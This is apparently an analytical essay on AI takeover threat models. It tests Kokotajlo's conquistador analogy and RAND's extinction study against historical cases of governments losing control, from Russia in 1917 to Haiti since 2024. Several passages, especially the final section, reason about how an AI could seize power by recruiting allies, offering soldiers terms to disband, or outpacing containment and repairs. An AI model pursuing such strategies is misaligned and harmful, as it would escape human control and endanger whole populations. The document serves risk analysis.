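Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and took its emperor hostage. The inhabitants drove him out in the summer of 1520. Smallpox then reached the city and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, who had reigned for about eighty days. Cortés returned in May 1521. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) estimates that he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades.

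The Aztec government had already survived the smallpox epidemic when the siege began. It had a new emperor, Cuauhtémoc, and its warriors fought for nearly three months while the people in the city starved. Smallpox surely weakened the defence, though it had killed many on the other side as well. An army of local enemies still had to surround the city and destroy much of it before the government fell.

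In Peru, a disease that many historians think was smallpox killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac around 1527, and his chosen heir died at about the same time. With both dead, two other sons fought a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa had just won it when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited him to a meeting and seized him. The Spaniards gave orders through their hostage for months, killed him, and then governed through puppet rulers with the help of Incas who had backed the losing side in the civil war. Manco Inca, one of the puppets, rebelled in 1536, and the last independent Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

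Iran's Assembly of Experts replaced Ali Khamenei in eight days, but the Incas had no fixed rule about which son should inherit, and the epidemic had killed the old ruler's chosen heir. The epidemic may be why Pizarro met a divided empire, though Atahualpa would probably have ruled a reunited one if Pizarro had not come.

### The conquests as a precedent for AI takeover

Kokotajlo, who later led the project behind *AI 2027*, used these conquests to answer the common argument that an AI starting with few resources could not take over the world without some godlike technology. He replied that the conquistadors also started with almost nothing, knew little about the countries they invaded, and fought among themselves. Their technology and cunning, he said, were better than their opponents' but not by a huge margin.

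He added a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized a chain of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a small force can grow. An AI might do the same with human followers who have better software than their rivals.

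Disease is the most obvious objection to Kokotajlo's argument. When readers raised it, he added a caveat limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. His best evidence against the caveat is Albuquerque, who succeeded without plague or civil war. But Albuquerque wanted ports, had support from home and never tried to bring down a large empire from within. Both empires that fell had lost a ruler to disease within the previous few years.

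Another objection is that the word "Spanish" is misleading, because most of the soldiers were native allies. Kokotajlo himself says that they made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, and his estimates for the final assault imply about 99. One reader, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were already enemies and were looking for allies against one another. To the Tlaxcalans, the war looked like a chance to defeat an old rival with foreign help. This makes it less surprising that so few Spaniards won, though it also supports Kokotajlo's view that takeover depends on diplomacy.

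Spanish control was also shallow at first. The conquerors did not speak the local languages, so they left local lords in place and took the tribute those lords had collected before. This matters less to the AI argument than it seems to, since an AI that governed through existing officials would still have taken power.

Kokotajlo's choice of cases is also open to question. Asked about failures, he thought that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He defends his choice on the grounds that the Aztecs and Incas were the two largest empires there and both fell. But two cases are a very small sample, and he describes himself as a non-historian.

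I think the conquests are good evidence that a small outsider can bring down a divided state, but poor evidence about a united one. An AI seeking an ally like Tlaxcala today would need an armed faction that wanted the government gone and was willing to fight. Iran's Kurdish groups had American weapons this year but did not launch an offensive.

### Could AI kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined a much more extreme outcome, human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone,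 not whether it would want to.

RAND researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to wipe out humanity, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Geoengineering came closer, because industry could in principle make enough of certain powerful greenhouse gases to leave the planet uninhabitable, but the researchers could not see what AI would add to such a plot.

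The study calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of a population of 8.1 billion would leave about 810,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. It judges that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come closer than that to killing everybody it reached. Reaching everybody would be difficult, because isolated communities would shut themselves off, as American Samoa did. The attacker would then need to find the survivors, and an AI would have to do that after losing the people who maintain its power stations and data centres. The study "cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction by this route.

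Vermeer lists four things an AI would need for any of the three plans: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns of extinction from AI, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It objected that a superintelligent AI need not use any of RAND's three methods, and that people cannot predict what something far cleverer than they are would do. More usefully, it argued that an AI could take control first and kill people later, if at all. Its example was the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 of the 9 million people in the Netherlands, or about 0.01 per cent. The Netherlands then surrendered.

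Rotterdam is a weak example because the Dutch army was already close to defeat, but it is still true that taking power over people almost never requires killing most of them. One reader of the reply defended RAND, saying that it had deliberately asked a narrow question and that the critics had offered no concrete strategy of their own. Both sides can be right, because a study of whether AI could kill every human would not show whether AI could overthrow a government.

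The death rate that matters for state collapse lies somewhere between Rotterdam's 0.01 per cent and RAND's 99.99 per cent. Western Samoa's administration survived the loss of 22 per cent of the population, and England's survived the loss of perhaps 40 per cent or more, but neither had to run an electricity grid.

### Keeping essential workers on the job

Governments could do a good deal before a pandemic starts to limit absence from work. Patel and colleagues studied three near-worst cases: a lethal disease that spreads very fast, one that infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists and multiplies in the environment. They focused on equipment such as respirators, air cleaners and sealed shelters, because drugs and vaccines for a new disease would probably arrive too late for the first wave.

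They aimed to keep at least half of all vital workers (those who keep food, water, power and other essential services running) from falling ill, a threshold they call arbitrary. Nobody knows how many absences a modern water or power system can withstand, and this is probably the most important unknown in the whole subject. They also assumed that the government acted at once, that the public obeyed, and that the disease killed everyone it infected, though they doubted that such a pathogen was biologically plausible. On those assumptions, they judged that physical defences could plausibly work. Of the things these defences depend on, public obedience would be the hardest to secure in advance.

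The United States has far fewer respirators than it would need in an extreme pandemic. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that about 27 million vital workers would need 33 million high-grade reusable respirators in the first three months. National, military and hospital stockpiles hold about 1.5 million, and factories, shops and private workplaces bring the total to about 7 million. These estimates are rough, but even the highest estimate of supply is below the lowest estimate of demand.

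They do find that a government could overcome the shortage by first protecting the people who make and deliver respirators, so that production could continue for everyone else. These workers would need only about 270,000 respirators, and the national stockpile probably holds more than that. Mulhall and colleagues also suggest housing key staff at their workplaces, which would protect them from infection at home and might ease some of their fear of infecting their families.

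In 2026, Smith and colleagues, in a team led by Anton Shenk, published the results of Viral Uplift, a second set of crisis exercises at RAND. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The team ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject specialists.

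Players disagreed about whether AI merely worsened existing biological threats or changed their nature, whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them, and what should trigger retaliation. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. Like the Robot Insurgency game, this one is not evidence of how likely its scenario is. The scenario does include a danger that was absent during the Black Death, because governments with nuclear weapons would suspect one another of having caused the outbreak.

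### Beyond the historical record

No state has faced several engineered pathogens at once. The closest case is colonial Mexico, where smallpox, measles and other diseases struck in repeated waves and the native population fell by perhaps 80 to 90 per cent over a century. Spanish rule continued, but many of the rulers had survived the same diseases as children, and new settlers kept arriving from Europe. Nobody would have immunity to a newly engineered disease. People who recovered from one pathogen could catch the next, so a power company might lose the same operators to illness more than once.

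A very lethal disease that infected most of the world would be unprecedented. Ebola killed a large share of its patients but reached few people. The 1918 influenza infected about 500 million, but it killed most of those infected only in places like the worst-hit households of Western Samoa. A disease that infected 60 per cent of a country and killed 30 per cent of the infected would kill 18 per cent of the population. That is a smaller share than Western Samoa lost, but the dead would include surgeons, grid operators and army officers, who take years to train.

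The Soviet Union lost around 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14 per cent of its population, and its government kept control. Those deaths were spread over four years, and many were in enemy-occupied areas. The Black Death also took about four years to cross Europe, so some regions were recovering before others had fallen ill, whereas an infected airline passenger can now reach another continent in a day. No industrial state has lost a tenth of its people to disease within a few months, and the *AI 2027* story, in which a pathogen kills nearly everyone within hours, is even further from any recorded case.

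## When governments have lost control

Most governments have kept control through bombing, hunger, blackouts and plague. Eight governments that lost control, from Russia in 1917 to Haiti since 2024, are the best evidence of what has to go wrong. In each case, soldiers and police stopped carrying out the government's orders or became too weak to carry them out.

### Two monarchies at war

On 8 March 1917, International Women's Day, women marched through Petrograd, then Russia's capital, and hundreds of thousands of people joined them over the next few days. Food was short, wages had fallen behind prices, and people were tired of the war. The government had about 150,000 soldiers in the city. Lohr and Sanborn (2017) describe them in *1917* as mostly new recruits waiting to go to the front and older men who thought their call-up unfair, along with some captured deserters whom the army meant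 to send back. When officers ordered the garrison to shoot demonstrators, soldiers led by the Pavlovskii regiment took their weapons into the streets to stop the shooting. Within a day half the garrison was in revolt, and most of the rest stayed neutral. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March.

The garrison mutinied because its soldiers did not want to fire on civilians or go to the front, not because they were poorly supplied. Lohr and Sanborn point out that in early 1917 the Russian army was larger and better supplied, relative to its enemies, than at any other time in the war.

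The generals also contributed to the tsar's fall. Read (2014), in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)*, asks why a monarchy that had withstood opposition from almost the whole of society for over a year from 1905 fell after a few days of unrest in one city. Some historians attribute this mainly to six of the seven front commanders, who sent the tsar telegrams urging him to abdicate because they thought Russia would fight better without him. They also called off troops who were already on their way to retake the capital. This account fits well with that of the mutiny, because a tsar who had lost his garrison might still have used the army at the front if its commanders had been willing.

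In 1905 the Russian army had mostly obeyed the tsar. Theda Skocpol's *France, Russia, China* (1976) compares the revolutions of 1905 and 1917, which involved many of the same groups with the same grievances. The war Russia lost to Japan in 1904–05 was far away and relatively small, and the tsar ended it soon after defeat became obvious. He promised reforms to buy time, brought troops home from the Far East and used them to put down the revolt. In 1917 he could not get out of the First World War, and the men guarding his capital had good reason to want it over.

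Russia's new rulers then made the loss of control much worse. They ordered the disarming of every police station in the capital and abolished the national police department within days. In March and April, there were ten times as many reported murders as in the same months of 1916, and fourteen times as many reported thefts. About two million soldiers deserted between March and October. Lohr and Sanborn conclude that hardly any working state remained when the Bolsheviks seized power that autumn.

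The German monarchy fell almost as fast. In late October 1918 the naval command prepared a last battle against the British fleet, although the government was already asking for an armistice. Sailors at Wilhelmshaven refused to sail. The navy arrested about 1,000 of them and sent them to Kiel for trial, where a military patrol shot people protesting the arrests. German History in Documents and Images' *Sailors' Uprising in Wilhelmshaven (November 6, 1918)* reports that about 40,000 soldiers, sailors and workers joined the revolt. Red flags flew over the ships at Kiel on 5 November, according to Jones's *Kiel Mutiny*, and revolutionaries controlled Hamburg the next day. On 9 November General Wilhelm Groener told the Kaiser that the army would march home in good order, but not under his command. The high command had just asked 39 front-line officers whether their men would fight for the Kaiser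 against the revolution, and only one had said yes.

The Social Democrats, the largest party in parliament, took over that afternoon, and most civil servants stayed at their desks. Hunger had killed several hundred thousand German civilians by then, but soldiers had eaten much better. The revolt was set off by an order to die in a war that was already lost. For weeks afterwards the new government had hardly any troops it could rely on. Groener marched ten divisions into Berlin in December to restore order, and within about two weeks nearly all the men had gone home. Throughout this time, trains kept running and officials kept issuing ration cards.

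### Italy lost its leader, then its army

Italy in 1943 shows that a leader can fall without the government losing control. Allied troops landed in Sicily on 10 July. In the early hours of 25 July the Fascist Grand Council, Mussolini's most senior colleagues, voted by 19 to 8 to ask the king to take back command of the armed forces. The king dismissed Mussolini that afternoon, and military police arrested him as he left. The Fascist militia, which had hundreds of thousands of members and existed to defend the regime, did nothing. The army and police obeyed the king and his new prime minister, Marshal Pietro Badoglio.

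The Italian state lost control six weeks later. On 8 September Badoglio announced an armistice with the Allies, while large German forces were already in the country. He and the king fled Rome before dawn the next day and left their generals with orders so vague that many did not know whether to fight the Germans. Some units fought anyway. Most went home or waited for instructions that never came, and within days the Germans had disarmed about a million men and begun deporting more than 600,000 of them to camps. This happened so quickly because the invader was present. In a country at peace, soldiers without orders would probably have stayed in their barracks until orders arrived.

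### Somalia and Iraq

Siad Barre, who ruled Somalia from 1969, lost a war against Ethiopia in 1978 and survived a coup attempt a few weeks later. After that he gave the best commands to men from a few clans he trusted and armed friendly clans against hostile ones. By 1990 the United States had cut off his military aid, and many soldiers were unpaid and lived by looting. The army broke up along clan lines. Rebels began fighting in the capital, Mogadishu, at the end of December, and Barre fled about four weeks later.

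The rebels who drove out Somalia's president, Siad Barre, immediately split between two leaders, who shelled each other's parts of the city. No government controlled most of the country for at least the next two decades. Famine killed more than 200,000 people in 1992, partly because armed men stole the food. This is the closest of the eight cases to societal collapse, but people still organised a good deal without a state. Traders went on using the old banknotes, private companies built phone networks, and clan elders in the north set up their own government, Somaliland.

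In 1991 Saddam Hussein's government survived the wrecking of its power grid and a revolt in most of Iraq's provinces, because the Republican Guard stayed loyal and the American army stopped short of Baghdad. In 2003 the Americans advanced to Baghdad. Most Iraqi soldiers left their units before they met American troops, and the government fell in three weeks.

No Iraqi group was ready to replace Saddam's government, since he had killed possible rivals throughout his career. The invaders had also brought too few troops to police the country, and looters stripped most of the ministries in Baghdad. In May 2003 the American administrator formally dissolved the army, leaving some 400,000 armed and trained men without pay, and many of them joined the insurgency. The invasion removed Saddam, but the looting and the decision to dissolve the army did much of the damage to the Iraqi state.

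### Nine days in Afghanistan, eleven in Syria

On paper the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police in the summer of 2021, against perhaps 75,000 Taliban fighters. The government's real force was much smaller, because commanders drew wages for men who did not exist. Some police had not been paid for months. New York Times reporters visited a police unit near Kandahar whose food for the day was a box of slimy potatoes.

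Most units had depended on American air strikes to rescue them and on foreign contractors to keep Afghan aircraft flying. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to leave. Taliban commanders then went from outpost to outpost, offering money and safe passage to anyone who surrendered, and the agreement made their prediction of victory much more believable. The contractors left in the summer of 2021. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August, after the president had fled. About 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in twenty years of war, so cowardice hardly explains the army's collapse. Its special forces fought hard to the end, but they were exhausted and there were too few of them.

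Syria's government fell almost as quickly. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group once part of al-Qaeda, attacked west of Aleppo. They took the city within about three days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December. Ordinary soldiers earned well under 50 dollars a month, and many bribed their officers to let them stay at home. A week into the offensive, President Bashar al-Assad raised army pay by half, but this came too late. The allies who had rescued him earlier in the civil war did not rescue him again. Russia was busy in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah that autumn, and Iran pulled its officers out.

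Both rebel groups were ready to govern. The Taliban had run Afghanistan in the 1990s and kept shadow governors in the provinces. HTS had run Idlib province for years with its own ministries, and it brought Idlib's prime minister to Damascus.

Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024 are the best evidence that a state can fall within days. Both governments fell quickly because their armies stopped fighting, and the rebels did not need to paralyse either country first. Most of Kabul's services were still working when the Taliban arrived. Assad had stayed in power for years while many Syrians got only a few hours of state electricity a day.

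How fast these governments fell also depends on the date you count from. The Taliban began their last offensive in May and held much of the countryside by July, but they had been fighting for nearly twenty years. Syria's civil war was in its fourteenth year when the government fell. A sudden attack on a state with a paid, confident army would start from a very different position.

### Haiti's missing army

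Haiti's government was so weak that it took little force to bring it down. It had abolished its army in 1995 and later rebuilt only a tiny one, so roughly 10,000 police had to protect nearly 12 million people. On 29 February 2024, while the prime minister, Ariel Henry, was in Kenya arranging for foreign police to help, allied gangs attacked police stations, government buildings and the airport. Over the next few days they freed about 4,000 prisoners. Henry could not fly home, and on 11 March he agreed to resign.

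The police did not mutiny, though many had emigrated in previous years and those who remained were badly outgunned. Political parties and civic groups negotiated a council to run the country, and a Kenyan-led force arrived that June, but for more than a year it had only about 1,000 of the 2,500 officers its backers had planned. In 2025 UN officials estimated that gangs held about 90 per cent of the capital. The gangs could keep out a prime minister, but they did not take over the ministries, and they could make good money from extortion and kidnapping without governing.

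Haiti may not meet the definition of government loss of control, because officials still work in much of the south and north. It is the only one of the eight cases in which the government lost control over several years, with no war and no single moment of defeat. Other governments with very small security forces could lose control in the same way.

### Testing the conditions

Five conditions recur in these cases: the security forces are beaten, defect or dissolve; the ruling group splits; a rival is ready to take over; the security forces go without pay or food; and an invading army is in the country. Looking only at governments that lost control cannot show which of these conditions mattered, so the table also includes eight that survived heavy attack or mass revolt. Historians would dispute several entries.

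| Case | Forces stopped obeying or fighting | Rulers split | Rival ready to govern | Forces unpaid or hungry | Invaders in the country | Time to lose control, or time endured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost control** | | | | | | |
| Russia, 1917 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | In the west | 7 days |
| Germany, 1918 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 11 days |
| Italy, September 1943 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Days |
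| Somalia, 1991 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 4 weeks in the capital |
| Iraq, 2003 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | 3 weeks |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 9 days |
| Syria, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 11 days |
| Haiti, since 2024 | Overrun | Partly | No | Partly | No | Years |
| **Survived** | | | | | | |
| Russia, 1905 | Scattered mutinies | Partly | No | Partly | No | Over a year |
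| Britain, 1940–41 | No | No | No | No | No | 8 months of bombing |
| Germany, 1943–44 | No | Failed plot | No | No | On its borders | 2 years of bombing |
| Japan, 1945 | Failed coup | Yes | No | Partly | No | 5 months of firebombing |
| Iraq, 1991 | Many, but not the Guard | No | In the north | Yes | In the south | 6 weeks of bombing, then revolt |
| Serbia, 1999 | No | No | No | Partly | No | 78 days |
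| Ukraine, since 2022 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Nearly 5 years |
| Iran, 2026 | No | Partly | No | No | No | 9 months |

The state of the security forces almost perfectly separates governments that lost control from those that survived. This is partly circular, because a government that cannot get its forces to obey has lost control by definition, so the other columns are more informative. No other condition was present in every case of lost control, and each of the others occurred at least in part in some country whose government survived.

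Hunger and unpaid wages among soldiers did much to bring down the governments of Somalia, Afghanistan and Syria. But the Petrograd garrison had enough supplies, and the German army, though worn out, ate much better than the civilians around it. In 1991, retreating Iraqi soldiers were hungry, but enough of the Republican Guard still fought to keep the government in power. Failing to feed or pay the forces therefore helps to bring a government down, but governments can fall without it.

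A split among rulers matters mostly when it reaches military commanders. The Russian generals abandoned the tsar, and the Italian king ordered Mussolini's arrest. Japan's leaders were just as divided in August 1945, but when some officers tried to stop the surrender, the regional army command refused to join them. An outside attack can also unite divided rulers, as an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues it did in Iran.

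Having a rival ready to take power affects what happens after a government falls more than whether it falls. Germany and Syria had new governments within a day or so of the old ones falling. Somalia did not, and years of fighting followed. A rival may also hasten the fall, because soldiers are more willing to surrender to people who can offer them a safe journey home and keep their word.

Foreign invasion was decisive in Italy and Iraq, but it isn't enough by itself. An invading army has held about a fifth of Ukraine for most of the war, and the government has kept control of the rest. In Somalia, Afghanistan and Syria, the loss of foreign support mattered more. All three governments had relied on an outside power to help keep them in office, and they fell within a few years of losing that help, two of them within months. The loss of a foreign backer is worth adding to the list, although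 many governments have survived it, as Cuba did when the Soviet Union dissolved.

Soldiers of nearly all the governments that lost control had also come to believe their side would lose. That belief is not enough either, because most German soldiers in early 1945 expected defeat and kept fighting under officers who shot deserters. But it explains a good deal about how quickly governments lose control, because a soldier's view of whether his side will win depends on what other soldiers are doing.

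### Why an army can vanish in days

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model of crowds that fits armies well. Suppose a country has ten garrisons, and each will surrender once a certain number of others have. One will surrender unprompted, another when it hears that one has surrendered, another when it hears of two, and so on up to the most loyal, which will hold out until all nine others have surrendered. Each surrender sets off the next. If it takes a day for the news to arrive and the officers to decide, the whole army will have surrendered in ten days.

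If the garrison that would have surrendered after one defection waits for two instead, the unprompted surrender still happens, but no other garrison gives up after just one, so the collapse stops there. The average number of defections a garrison waits for rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. Measuring average loyalty would therefore barely distinguish the two armies, even though one collapses completely and the other loses a single garrison.

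This may be why outsiders so often get the timing wrong. In June 2021 American intelligence analysts thought the Afghan government could last six to twelve months after the troops left. They were probably right that many units would fight if others did. In Granovetter's model, a government may also be able to save all its other garrisons by paying the weakest one or sending it reinforcements on the first day. Assad's pay rise might have worked if he had ordered it in October, before the rebel offensive began.

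The model is easier to apply after a collapse than before one, because nobody can observe how many other defections it would take for a garrison to give up. It also applies only when soldiers hear about those defections. Afghan soldiers could follow the surrenders on their phones, but Italian units in 1943 fell apart because they could not find out what they were supposed to do. Cutting an army's communications could therefore slow a collapse that spreads through news of surrenders, but it could also cause one by leaving units without orders.

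### Who removes dictators

The largest body of statistics on this subject covers how dictators lose power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik lists all 316 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 who held office for at least a day and lost it by unconstitutional means. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Members of the dictator's own government, inner circle or security forces removed 205 of the 303, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

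A separate dataset gives nearly the same proportion. The doctoral thesis *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that coups accounted for 246 of 374 irregular exits from power, or 66 per cent.

Svolik attributes the pattern to the fact that no court can force a dictator to share power as he promised with the allies he needs to rule. The allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. Some dictators gradually gather so much power that their allies can no longer do so, and then the danger comes from elsewhere. He gives Saddam Hussein as an example, which fits the table. By 2003 nobody near Saddam could have removed him, and a foreign army overthrew him.

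Svolik's figures count the removal of dictators, which is different from a government losing control. Most of those 205 coups put a new man in charge of an army that kept obeying orders. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. Svolik also excludes leaders who died naturally in office or left office according to the rules, as well as democracies, where a coup or revolt may follow a different course.

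The divide between insiders and crowds is less sharp than the categories suggest, because crowds seem to have succeeded largely where soldiers or police chose not to stop them. Svolik's own example of an uprising is the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator. In December 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 turned on him at a rally his government had organised. He ordered the security forces to disperse it, but as protests spread across the country the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. In Belgrade in October 2000, the commander of a special police unit promised an opposition leader that it would stay out of the way, and the next day crowds stormed parliament and ended Milošević's rule.

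The pattern has also shifted since the period Svolik studied. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) extended his data to 2012. Coups caused about half of all autocrats' departures in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10 per cent in the last decade covered. The share leaving because of revolts rose from 4 per cent during the Cold War to 12 per cent after it, and to a quarter in 2010–12. Three years is too short to establish a trend, particularly when it includes the Arab uprisings. Coups have come back since then, in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon among other places. Protest has also become less effective. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) cites figures from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, according to which nonviolent movements succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s and 34 per cent of the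 time after 2010.

### War, debt and revolution

Skocpol asked why a few countries have had revolutions that changed the whole social order. Peasants in eighteenth-century France, tsarist Russia and imperial China had good reasons to revolt, but so did peasants in most places at most times. She therefore doubted that misery was the main explanation, and quoted the historian Christopher Lasch's line that "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution". In her account, revolutions became possible only when the state's administration and army had already broken down.

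She thought the breakdown usually started with pressure from abroad. States needed larger armies to compete with richer and better organised rivals, but in France and China the landowners within the government blocked the taxes to pay for them. The French crown fought in every general European war of the eighteenth century. Helping the American rebels finally exhausted its ability to borrow, so in 1787 it proposed new taxes. The high courts, whose judges were themselves rich landowners, resisted, and crowds came out to support them. Army officers, nearly all from privileged families, were reluctant to use force against the protests. By the time the crown and the upper classes fell out with everybody else, in 1789, many ordinary soldiers were on the side of the crowds. French soldiers lodged with civilians and went home to help with the harvest, and a number of the Paris guards had married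 local working women.

Skocpol also checked her argument against countries that avoided a successful revolution. Japan's reformers in the 1860s had little land of their own to protect, so they could tax and reorganise in time. Prussia in 1848 and Russia in 1905 had revolutions, but the army held together and they failed. Including these cases is better than looking only at successful revolutions. But three successful revolutions and a few comparison cases are too few for a statistical test, and all the countries were monarchies that lived off peasant farming.

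Barbara Geddes objected in 1990 that Skocpol had chosen cases in a way that favoured her theory. Geddes looked at Latin America and found several states that lost wars badly without having a revolution. The Iranian revolution of 1979 was a harder problem for the theory. The shah had plenty of oil money and an army of several hundred thousand that no foreign enemy had beaten. Skocpol accepted in 1982 that the movement against him had broken the state more or less deliberately, through strikes and huge demonstrations. War and debt are therefore common causes of state breakdown, but not the only ones. Her claim about armies has held up better, since the shah's generals declared the army neutral on 11 February 1979 and his government fell that evening.

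### Forecasting collapse

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, tried to predict instability two years ahead. The group listed 141 episodes of civil war, genocide, collapse of central authority or sharp turns away from democracy between 1955 and 2003, in countries with more than half a million people. For each of the 117 episodes it could use, it compared the country two years before the trouble started with three countries in the same region and year that stayed stable. It then looked for the few factors that best distinguished the unstable countries from the stable ones.

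Goldstone and colleagues tested dozens of variables and kept four. The most important was the type of government. The odds of instability in partial democracies with bitter factional politics, where each side treats an election as winner-takes-all, were about 37 times as high as in full autocracies, with a likely range from 13 to 101. Full democracies and full autocracies were both fairly stable. The odds were also higher in countries with high infant mortality, several neighbours at war or official discrimination against a minority. Income, population and mountainous terrain added nothing once the model included these four variables. Goldstone and colleagues had started from the view, taken from Skocpol and other scholars of revolution, that a united and competent government can defeat any insurgency, and the importance of government type in their results fits that view.

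The model identified about 80 per cent of cases correctly. In a test on 1995–2004, using only data available beforehand, 18 of the 21 new episodes occurred in the fifth of countries it ranked as most at risk. That group also included 233 cases with no episode, so a warning was right about 7 per cent of the time (18 in 251). Outside the group, episodes occurred in only 3 of 995 cases, or 0.3 per cent, so the ranking did separate higher-risk countries from lower-risk ones.

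James Vreeland objected that the coders who rated countries as factional were already counting some political violence, so the model might partly have been using unrest to predict unrest. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of factionalism hardly changed. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model performed best in the decade chosen to test it and relatively poorly afterwards, a criticism that has proved harder to answer. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies the model rated as safe, only partly explain this. The paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time.

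The model is also of limited use on the question of sudden collapse, because it forecasts the start of instability in stable countries, and most of the governments that lost control had been in trouble for years. Goldstone and colleagues date Somalia's episode of instability from May 1988, Iraq's from September 1980 and Afghanistan's from April 1978, and all three were still open when their data ended in 2003. By that dating, Afghanistan was in the forty-fourth year of a single episode when Kabul fell in 2021.

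## Which AI scenarios meet those conditions

Governments have lost control when their soldiers and police stopped obeying or were too weak to resist, so an AI attack would have to cause one or the other to topple a state. But most of the evidence comes from attacks by bombers, besieging armies, rebels and human hackers, and an AI might not behave like any of them. Four common objections are that the historical record understates the danger from AI, and a fifth is that the record overstates it.

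### How far the history carries over

Places that recovered quickly nearly always had help from somewhere undamaged. An AI that attacked every country in the same week would remove that help. Foreign donors pay for much of Ukraine's replacement equipment, and imported power can cover about two-fifths of its shortage at the winter peak. Ukraine's main lines run at 330 and 750 kilovolts, Soviet standards that western Europe hardly uses, so some of the most useful spare transformers came from Lithuania, which inherited the same system. Lithuania would have kept them if its own grid had been failing. On the hypothetical grid where a third of capacity stays out of service, halving the repair rate would raise that share to half.

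This is a good objection to any forecast of how long power cuts would last, but it is less relevant to whether governments would fall. Iraq repaired its systems slowly after 1991 with few foreign parts, as Iran has this year, and both governments kept control. The Black Death and the 1918 influenza also struck neighbouring countries at about the same time. If every country were in trouble, there might be no neighbouring army fit to invade, and invasion did much to bring down the governments of Italy in 1943 and Iraq in 2003. The governments most at risk would be those whose armies depend on a foreign backer, as Afghanistan's did, because a worldwide attack could remove every backer at once.

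The second objection is that an AI may not want a surrender. Japan in 1945 and Serbia in 1999 stopped the bombing by giving in, but an AI might have no demand that a government could meet, or the government might not know who was attacking it. The attack could then continue until the country's reserves ran out. However, soldiers also need somebody to surrender to, as the Afghans had in the Taliban and the defenders of Leningrad did not. An AI that wanted an army to disband would do better to make offers and honour them until other soldiers heard about it.

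An AI could also adapt and strike again faster than crews could repair the damage. Ukrainian engineers have roughly kept pace with Russia's changing targets, but AI agents might find a new way into a network within minutes of losing the old one. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Operators can still disconnect a system and run it by hand, and Iran's government has kept functioning while cut off from the global internet. The most dangerous attack would ruin machinery at many sites before operators could disconnect it. The nearest example is Stuxnet, which wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at one plant.

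There is least historical evidence about the fourth objection, that societies now depend far more on software. No rich country has lost most of its computers for a month. Ukraine comes closest to a test, because it is a highly digital country where millions of people carry their identity cards in a phone app. A week before the 2022 invasion, its parliament allowed ministries to move their data to foreign servers, and the ministries copied important registers abroad. Russian missiles hit a government data centre early in the war, but the state still had its records. Digital records were easier to back up than paper ones would have been, though storing them abroad again required countries that were not under attack.

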